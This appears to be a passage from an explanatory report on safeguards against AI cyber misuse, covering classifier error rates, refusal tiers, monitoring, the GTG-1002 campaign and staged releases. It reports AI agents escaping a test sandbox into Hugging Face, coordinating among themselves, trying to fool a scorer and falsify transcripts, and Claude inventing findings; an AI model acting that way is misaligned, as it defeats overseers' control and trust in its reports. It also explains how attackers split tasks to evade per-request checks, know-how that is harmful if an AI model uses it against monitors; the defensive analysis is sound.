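The share of flags that are correct is a poor way to choose between these rules, because the last rule has the highest share but misses more than four times as many malicious requests as the first. It is more useful to compare how many legitimate requests each change spares with how many more malicious ones it lets through. Moving from the original rule to the narrower one spares 8,991 legitimate requests but lets through 150 more malicious ones, or one for every 60 spared. Exempting verified users spares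 7,992 and lets through 19 more, or about one for every 420.

Verification works so well in this example because we assumed that attackers rarely pass it. If verified users also sent 80% of the malicious requests, the share of correct flags would stay at 9%, and most attackers would face no check. These figures are invented. The true share of malicious requests is hard to know because a developer can't count the ones it fails to recognise.

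A control that catches 95% of malicious requests may stop fewer than 95% of attackers, because they can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 versions of a request would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But failed attempts leave a record, which helps if someone is tracking the account.

Blocking 60 honest requests to stop one more malicious one is worthwhile only if the malicious one could do enough damage. That may well be the case for a model that can find and exploit zero-days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier Anthropic added after the US order in June flags even more harmless coding work. The margin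 also offers some protection against jailbreaks, since a minor jailbreak may unlock only the harmless requests within the margin.

Anthropic doesn't publish its error rates for cyber requests, but its billing rules suggest that it blocks them by mistake more often than biology requests. It charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model answers, because its false-positive rates for biology are among its lowest. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at the same point.

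### What Astra's 91.5% covers

In the OpenAI jailbreak test mentioned earlier, Astra's refusal rate was 91.5% (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%) and GPT‑5.6 Sol's was 59% (53.9–64.1%), so the gap is far too large to be chance. The test used a fixed set of prompts that OpenAI's attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had to do more than recognise attacks it had already seen.

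The comparison still favours Astra because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. OpenAI therefore expected Sol to score low, and prompts designed around Astra's weaknesses might lower its score too. The figure also covers only the model, without the classifiers that surround it in OpenAI's products. But the prompts did not change in response to Astra's answers, whereas a patient attacker would adapt theirs. OpenAI tested adaptive attackers separately and reports that Astra also improved on earlier models in those tests.

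Most people who ask Astra for forbidden help probably don't use such well-crafted jailbreaks, so the 91.5% figure doesn't mean that Astra lets through 8.5% of malicious requests in ordinary use.

The test includes no legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper and faster model, scored 87.5%, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse too much. To use Astra's result in the example above, we would also need to know how often Astra wrongly refuses defenders.

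### A stricter boundary for some accounts

OpenAI trained Astra with two refusal boundaries. The standard one allows many dual-use requests, while the stricter one refuses most of them. OpenAI applies the stricter boundary to accounts it judges to be higher-risk, for instance after repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for flaws on a large scale. It also considers more context when monitoring these users.

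The base-rate example shows why this can work. When the original classifier flagged requests from the general public, it was right about 9% of the time. Suppose OpenAI identifies a group of accounts that send 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The same classifier would stop 950 malicious requests and 90 legitimate ones, so about 91% of its flags would be right. OpenAI could then use a much broader rule for this group. If the rule caught 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate ones, about half its flags would still be right.

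This depends on OpenAI choosing the right accounts. Ines's ordinary work includes repeated requests for exploits, so she might be put in the high-risk group despite doing nothing wrong. She would then be refused answers that the public model normally gives, and rephrasing her questions might make her look even more like someone trying to get around the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that acting on whole accounts is a coarse tool and may prompt such users to apply for trusted access. Where one business account serves many people, the business can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the rest.

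The stricter boundary is milder than closing the account, so OpenAI can apply it on weaker evidence. An attacker can respond by opening a new account, which would start with the standard boundary unless OpenAI connected it to the old one.

### What should happen after a flag?

The harm done by the 9,990 mistaken flags depends on the response to a flagged request. The simplest response is a plain refusal, which gives nothing useful to either an attacker or Ines. A refusal is more useful to her if it comes with a safer kind of help or tells her how to apply for access.

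When Anthropic's classifiers flag an offensive cyber request to Fable 5 or Opus 5, Anthropic often passes it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, instead of blocking it. Opus 4.8 then answers if its own safeguards allow. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the user sees a notice and that a label shows which model wrote the reply. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, but the original request may then trigger the same check again. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses. Software that uses Anthropic's models through the API gets no fallback unless its developer has set one up.

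Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from abilities that the weaker model lacks. If Opus 4.8 could write the exploit for Harrow's shop just as well, the switch would protect Harrow only if Opus 4.8 refused. Many honest users lose little from the switch because the weaker model can handle their task, which makes a wide safety margin easier to justify.

However, the user has to know about the switch. If Ines thinks the strongest model has checked Harrow's code and found nothing, she may stop looking too early. Fortune (2026) describes the backlash when users learned that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to some requests about AI development, a policy disclosed in a 319-page document. Switching also complicates independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their test prompts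 were refused or sent to Opus 4.8.

When Astra seems to be exceeding its instructions in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the system may pause so the user can review what the model has done and decide whether to continue. Ines can catch a mistake that OpenAI's classifier can't be sure about because she knows which of Harrow's machines she may test. User review doesn't protect against misuse, because the thief would approve the action.

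Stopping the task is safer when nobody is available to review it or when the user may be the danger. If OpenAI's system pauses a task running through the API, the task ends and the user can't resume it. OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious link to security. Stopping a task midway can also do damage. If the model is halfway through updating Harrow's server, someone has to notice and finish the job.

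## What can monitoring catch that blocking misses?

The checks described so far each look at one request, one answer or one task. A patient attacker can divide the work so that every piece passes. Suppose that on Monday Harrow's thief asks a model what software a certain web shop seems to use. On Wednesday, from another account, she asks for a script that lists the machines on an office network. On Friday she asks how to copy a large database without slowing the server down. A shop owner, a network administrator and a database engineer might send the same requests, so a developer can't refuse them all without losing honest customers.

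Monitoring covers a whole series of interactions, so it can catch harm that may not be clear from any one of them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people repeatedly probing the safeguards, coordinating several accounts or presenting a threat as routine research. Another example is an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

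### How separate requests become a pattern

Grouping requests by account is easiest, but the thief used two accounts. Grouping them by conversation shows how an agent got from a harmless instruction to its hundredth command. Grouping them by target would connect the thief's accounts if Harrow's server name appeared in requests from both. Timing can reveal automation, because a person can't type several requests a second for hours. It can also show whether the requests follow the order of an attack.

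Weak evidence adds up when requests from the same account are considered together. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to send each request in a series. After the first request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 0.3%. Each further request triples the odds, so the chance rises to about 20% after five requests and 87% after eight.

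This assumes that each request is independent evidence, which is often false. Ines works through the same steps when she tests a client's network, so anyone who sees her first request should expect the rest. After eight requests she would look as suspicious as the thief. The number of targets may help tell them apart, since Ines works for one client at a time, but a large security company may work for thirty at once. A pattern is therefore a good reason to investigate an account, but often not enough to justify closing it.

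### From a signal to a better safeguard

An investigation starts with a signal, such as a classifier's flag, an unusual rate of requests or a tip from outside. Anthropic found the 832 banned accounts in its study through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat-intelligence team, according to Guru and colleagues. Staff or another model then discard obvious mistakes and rank the remaining signals by possible harm. A human reviewer reads the surrounding conversations, looks for related accounts and tries to find out whether the user has permission.

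It is hard to decide when to suspend the thief's account. Suspending it ends the model's help at once, but it also alerts her, and she may move to accounts that the investigators haven't found. If they wait, they may learn who else is involved. Waiting might be reasonable while she is only reading about web shops, but it is much harder to justify once she is inside Harrow's network.

The developer should also warn the victims, though it may know a victim only by a server name in the attacker's prompts. Harrow needs to know which machines the thief reached and which passwords to replace. Other defenders need indicators, which are traces they can search for in their own records, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files. Descriptions of the attacker's behaviour stay useful for longer than network addresses, which an attacker can change within minutes.

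Sharing descriptions requires a common vocabulary. Guru and colleagues passed some of their results to Verizon for its annual report on data breaches, but found that MITRE ATT&CK had no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack by itself. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques typical of its highest-risk accounts. It is also developing signals for autonomous operations that ATT&CK doesn't describe. Monitoring improves blocking in this way, though often only after someone has carried out the attack.

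### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002, the attacker behind the largely automated intrusions of 2025, divided its work this way. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

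The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The software they had built around Claude split each operation into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of the model, and kept track of the operation as a whole. Each task looked legitimate by itself, so checking any single request would have revealed little. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

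The group's operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

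Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. It notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Monitoring found a campaign that had got past Claude's refusals, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the group's first request, so outsiders can't calculate how long the campaign went unnoticed. The company's public report also contains no network addresses or file fingerprints, so other defenders can't use it to search their own records for the group or test the attribution to China.

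The claim that AI did 80–90% of the work also deserves caution. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and acknowledges that it can see only activity on Claude. The company could not observe the hours people spent building the attack software or working with other tools. The figure is more convincing as a share of the hands-on work that passed through Claude than as a share of the whole campaign.

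### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a cyber test and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had malicious intentions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The test had 898 tasks, and no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks began searching their surroundings for another way to succeed.

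The agents were supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A monitor designed to detect malicious users would miss either goal.

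OpenAI had several chances to notice before July 11, as its timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a shared internal service | An OpenAI team saw instances of forbidden internet access, but agents continued to use the route in June |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator's rights over that service | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff investigated and let the test continue |
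| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and allowed cyber tests to resume on July 7 |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | OpenAI's timeline records no alert |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the theft of credentials and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | Gained wide access to OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping the tests that day |

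OpenAI learned of its role on July 20, nine days after the break-in began. The discovery began with an alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail. It is also a good example of how sharing indicators can help, because comparing their findings was enough for the two companies to see that they were probably investigating the same attack.

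The earlier failures were mostly of judgement. In June the monitoring tool worked, and staff traced the activity to the right test and found the message board, but they decided not to stop the test. In July, OpenAI's incident response leaders did not know about the board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. A more sensitive alarm would have made little difference, because staff had already decided that the activity was tolerable.

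METR's work independently supports the account of how the agents behaved, but not the account of how OpenAI responded. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and they did not assess the events of May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they said the agents were often unreliable.

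### How soon must somebody act?

A monitor prevents harm only if somebody can act on its alerts before the attack path is complete. An alert that arrives after the thief has copied Harrow's customer records can help the police and the customers, but it can't prevent the theft. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator's access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so a team that read its alerts once a day could have seen none of them until the agents already had that access.

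The events of July 19 show how much agents can do in the few hours between an alert and a response. OpenAI received the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took full control of an underlying machine. Most of the serious steps in OpenAI's timeline for that day came after the alert.

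OpenAI has since changed its monitoring and how it expects staff to respond to alerts. Automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of its frontier models during reinforcement learning and evaluations, and the company aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor's finding. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Meeting both limits on July 19 would have stopped the tests by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets.

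The new default, which treats uncertainty as a reason to stop a test, matters as much as the speed. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every test of a given kind at once and end a test if nobody responds when paged.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI was judging its own system after it knew what to look for. A page also might not have prevented the break-in, since in June people received an alert and let the test continue.

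A monitor can also prevent damage if it checks an action before the model carries it out. OpenAI's coding app has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But it adds delay and cost to every action it reviews, which is easier to accept for a few risky commands than for everything a model does.

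Because any monitor may catch a problem late, OpenAI has also tightened the isolation around its tests. High-risk work now runs in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it is not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service. The company also removed from this environment the shared service that the agents had used. These barriers give responders more time, since an agent that gets through one still has to get through another.

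Monitors also need trustworthy records. The agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the test's scorer to read them. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Both findings can be true if the monitors use a separate record the agents can't alter. An accurate record of actions may still leave out what the model was thinking, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

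### Customers whose data nobody keeps

A developer can link a request made on Friday to one made on Monday only if it has kept the earlier one. OpenAI normally keeps logs of API use, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't accept that, so approved customers can have Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI deletes the content after processing each request. Until recently, OpenAI's automated checks on these customers looked at each interaction separately, so the thief's three requests would probably have passed.

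Anthropic required all business customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, including those with an earlier agreement that it would keep nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that detection depends on comparing data across time and accounts. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic logs any human access to the data, does not train on it and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The time limit protects customers, but if an attacker waits six weeks between steps, the data from one step may be deleted before the next.

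In August 2026, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. An automated system examines a customer's related interactions in storage that the customer controls, or in encrypted storage at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff learn only what type of problem the system found and how severe it is. The customer receives the full alert and can decide whether to show OpenAI the conversations behind it. By late November, the company's documentation listed these arrangements:

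| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are kept | What OpenAI's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logging | At OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | Logged prompts and answers |
| Zero Data Retention | Nowhere, with narrow exceptions | The result of checks on single interactions |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The type and severity of an alert |
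| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | At OpenAI, encrypted | The type and severity of an alert, unless the law requires more |
| Safety Retention | At OpenAI, if a classifier flags the content | The flagged content |

Private Safety Processing works best when the customer is honest. If a bank employee misuses the model, the bank gets a detailed alert and has good reason to investigate, but if the customer is a front company for a criminal gang, the alert goes to the gang. OpenAI can still suspend the account, but it has to decide based on only a category and a severity level, and a wrongly suspended customer may have to reveal confidential work to regain access. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

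OpenAI can impose Safety Retention, the last row of the table, on a particular customer if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Safety Retention lets people read what the classifiers flag. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would give a dishonest customer time to leave.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will roll out gradually from autumn 2026, will keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until then, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so for them it has at least temporarily given up the stored data it had called necessary for effective detection. This may be a reasonable risk with well-known companies, although vetting them does not rule out a stolen account or a dishonest employee.

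### The work of reading alerts

Stored data is of little use if nobody has time to review the alerts it produces. Suppose 500,000 accounts use a model in one week, and 100 of them belong to attackers. A monitor that flags 90% of the attackers and 0.5% of everyone else would produce about 2,590 alerts, of which 90 would be correct. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 860 hours, or a full working week for 22 people. Serious cases take much longer. GTG-1002, for example, took ten days to investigate.

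Using models for the first reading reduces this work. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from that campaign. But if a model wrongly dismisses an alert, the people who would have understood it may never see it, so reviewers should also check a sample of dismissed alerts. Automated monitoring can also require significant computing power. OpenAI reports that this is true of its own monitoring, which covers all external use of Astra with tools and looks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions.

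Developers can also reduce false alarms by permitting more. Anthropic claims its newest cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search for software flaws, though it still isn't allowed to write exploits for them. This helps Ines, but it leaves monitoring to catch anyone who uses Fable 5.1 to find flaws and then writes the exploits elsewhere.

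### Models that run out of sight

The thief could also write the exploits with an open-weight model on her own computer, where its developer can't monitor her. A company whose model she used for only part of the work would see only that part. If she split the work among three companies' models, the companies would have to share indicators to reconstruct the attack.

The target can still monitor activity on its own network, whichever model the attacker uses. Hugging Face detected the intruder before it knew that an AI developer's test was responsible, and it had begun replacing stolen credentials before OpenAI called.

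## When does a staged release help?

A developer can no longer block or monitor use of a model once people can download its parameters, so a staged release makes them available last, if at all. It can also give defenders a new capability before attackers have it, but this helps only if the defenders repair their software in that time.

### Five stages

A release can have up to five stages. Developers have no agreed standard for when to move to the next stage, so the conditions in the last column are suggestions.

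| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo | What should permit the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated internal use | Which attack paths the model can complete, and whether it stays within its instructions | Nearly everything, unless the model gets out or someone steals it | The isolation holds during the hardest tests |
| Outside testers | Whether the results hold up for people who didn't build the model | The testers' access, but not what they have learned | Testers confirm the estimate of capability, and customers' accounts are secure |
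| Vetted defenders | How well the model works on real software, and how fast repairs follow | Customers' access, but not the exploits they already have | Safeguards withstand skilled attackers, and monitoring works fast enough to limit harm |
| General access with safeguards | How real attackers behave, and how often the safeguards block honest users | Future access, but not help already given | The model adds little to what attackers can already get, even with every safeguard removed |
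| Downloadable weights | Only what users choose to share or outsiders discover | Almost nothing | There is no next step |

The developer can undo less with each stage of the release. If Harrow's thief gets an exploit from a public model, closing her account doesn't take the exploit away. Even the first stage is reversible only if the isolation works, and it failed when OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems.

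A check is useful only if a bad result could change the release plan. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, about a week before Moonshot planned to release the model's parameters. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks but beat GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks.

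Weak safeguards are a good reason to delay releasing a hosted model. They matter less for a model that anyone will soon be able to download, because users can remove even strong safeguards. The capability result therefore mattered more for Moonshot than the safeguard result, and the company still had a few days to act on it.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic went through the middle stages in public during 2026, and said along the way what it would need before a wider release.

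| Date in 2026 | Who received access | What Anthropic said about wider release |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview: 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | It first needed safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs |
| May 22 | No new group | No company yet had strong enough safeguards |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview: about 150 more organisations | It had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed |
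| June 9 | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: existing users of Mythos Preview | The safeguards were now robust enough |
| August 21 | Mythos 5, through a code-scanning tool: business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans | Vetted defenders would get broader access later |
| October 6 | Mythos 5.1 and other models: security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers | Future models would join the same programme |

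The first group included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The often-quoted figure of 40 organisations covers only the second group (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the 150 organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

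In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to release other models of the same class later, and planned to try new safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk. This is a sensible way to stage a release, because a safeguard failure does less damage on a weaker model.

The condition for general release did not specify a test or a number, however, so outsiders could not tell when Anthropic had met it. On June 2 the company said that the necessary safeguards did not exist, and a week later it released Fable 5. The final test results may have arrived in between, or the first statement may have been overcautious. To support the release, Anthropic said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses. It also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards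 one in brief testing. The release would have been allowed under a rule that no tester may find a universal jailbreak, but not if the rule also barred progress towards one. A developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Offensive cyber requests to Fable 5 usually go to the weaker Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 answers them for approved users. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in Anthropic's early data never switched to Opus 4.8, so the public got nearly all the model's other abilities. Anthropic could keep the cyber capability at the third stage while the rest of the model moved to the fourth.

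The weakness of this split is that the defenders' head start depends on the safeguards. Anyone with a good enough jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into something close to Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of the US order over a reported jailbreak.

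In August, Anthropic found a way to share the capability without giving customers direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They can't send the model their own instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit. But if Harrow's shop runs on open-source software, the thief has the same code and could try to have it scanned. A list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to her even without an exploit, so the tool still has to check who owns the code.

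### What the delay has to achieve

A head start protects Harrow only if defenders find the flaw, check and report it, write a fix, and install the fix on Harrow's server before attackers get the capability. A long enough delay in any one step may make the fix arrive too late, even if the earlier steps are done.

The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maintainer privately and gives them time to fix the flaw before publishing it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out these steps:

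- A human security researcher generally confirms the finding, and Anthropic includes a suggested fix where it can.
- Anthropic reports the flaw and aims to publish it after 90 days, or once the maintainer releases a patch, if that comes sooner. A maintainer who is making progress may get 14 more days.
- If the maintainer doesn't answer within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
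- After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.
- If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target for a fix is seven days.

Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to write patches. That request is reasonable for unpaid volunteers, but each week a report is delayed shortens the head start by a week.

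### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of what Mythos Preview and its other models have found in its search of open-source software. These totals are as of November 2, almost seven months after Project Glasswing began.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
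| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports sent after this review | 1,862 |
| Reports sent without it | 3,225 |
| All reports sent | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only about one in six findings. Fewer than a third of the findings they confirmed had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many real flaws had not been reported because it and the firms lacked the capacity. Maintainers had patched about 12% of all the flaws reported.

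The share of reports patched has doubled from 6% on May 22, but the backlog has grown too. Over the 164 days between the two counts, maintainers received about 149 new reports a week and patched about 23. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no more.

Many of those 4,458 probably don't need a patch, since most reports didn't go through the outside review and may be false alarms. Some may also have patches that Anthropic missed because the maintainer published no advisory. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered its totals in November after finding many duplicate reports.

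The time each flaw took to fix would be a more useful measure. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that figure probably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases. The totals also limit how fast maintainers can have worked. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 findings reported by May 22, about 61% of those findings would have had no known patch more than five months later.

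In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) independently compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger about five months into the project. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The true backlog of serious flaws may therefore be much smaller than Claude's ratings suggest. The inflated ratings also slow repair, because maintainers can't tell what to fix first when nearly everything is marked urgent.

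Companies that find flaws in their own code can skip much of this process. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Customers using Anthropic's scanning tool with the publicly available Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster than open-source repair largely because the customers were fixing their own code. These successes may not be typical, since Anthropic has not said how many of the more than ten thousand serious flaws its Glasswing partners found now have a fix.

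These totals don't measure how many users have installed a patch. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be in wide use, and the Microsoft figures mentioned earlier suggest that some servers remain unpatched for more than ten weeks.

### How long before open-weight models catch up?

A rival's hosted model, a jailbreak or a theft could end the head start that a staged release gives defenders. An open-weight model ends it most completely, because nobody can withdraw it. On July 17, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

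AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, then ten runs on its simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not a leading model even then. The 4-to-7-month range therefore understates how far DeepSeek's model trailed the leading models on long attacks.

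The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full run on the network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Opus model. A gang that can't afford many attempts with one model might afford dozens with a cheaper one.

AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tasks, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But it compared them with closed models from before Mythos Preview, and it warns that the results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

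If open-weight models lag Mythos Preview by 4 to 7 months, counting from April 7, they would reach its level between early August and early November. At the November count, in the last week of that period, 12% of reported flaws had been patched.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that GLM-5.3 did reach that level, and that little public evidence of harm had appeared more than a month after its release. He had concluded that the world would have coped even if Mythos had become open-weight in April. After a wave of critical flaws became public in October, he largely kept this view but said he was nervous about it.

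Lambert's observation is a good reason not to expect disaster on the day the gap closes. He describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to attract visitors, choose victims and avoid getting caught. However, a month without reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not notice a theft for months.

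### When repair takes longer than the gap

Suppose a developer gives a restricted model to people who check open-source software, and they look for flaws in the program behind Harrow's web shop. They find a serious one in two weeks. Checking and reporting it takes eight weeks because other findings are ahead of it. The maintainer needs six weeks to write a fix that breaks nothing else, and Harrow takes ten weeks to install it, so the whole process takes 26 weeks.

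If an open-weight model with the same ability appears after seven months (about 30 weeks), Harrow is safe from this flaw with four weeks to spare. If it appears after four months (about 17 weeks), the thief has nine weeks to find the flaw herself.

Finding the flaw faster would barely help, since that step takes only two weeks. Cutting the wait for checking from eight weeks to two would reduce the danger period to three weeks. Automatic updates that install the fix within a week would remove the danger period but leave no margin. With both changes, the whole process would take 11 weeks. In this example, spending money on reviewers and automatic updates does more good than spending it on a better model for finding flaws.

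Restricting the model for longer would not help Harrow either, because the deadline depends on when another developer releases an equally capable one. The first developer may have some influence over that date, since rivals can train their models on a strong model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has a classifier on Fable 5 that tries to detect this.

The example also leaves out a danger that begins when the maintainer publishes the fix in week 16. Anyone can then compare the old and new versions of the open-source code to see what changed, and a capable model makes that comparison easier. Anthropic withholds the technical explanation for 45 days, but the changed code is already public, and the wait ends 25 days before Harrow installs the fix.

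A single company may gain less from partial repair than it seems. If the shop has five serious flaws that each let someone in, and Harrow fixes four in time, the thief can still use the fifth. The four repairs help more if the thief doesn't know which flaw remains, or if her attack path needs several flaws at once.

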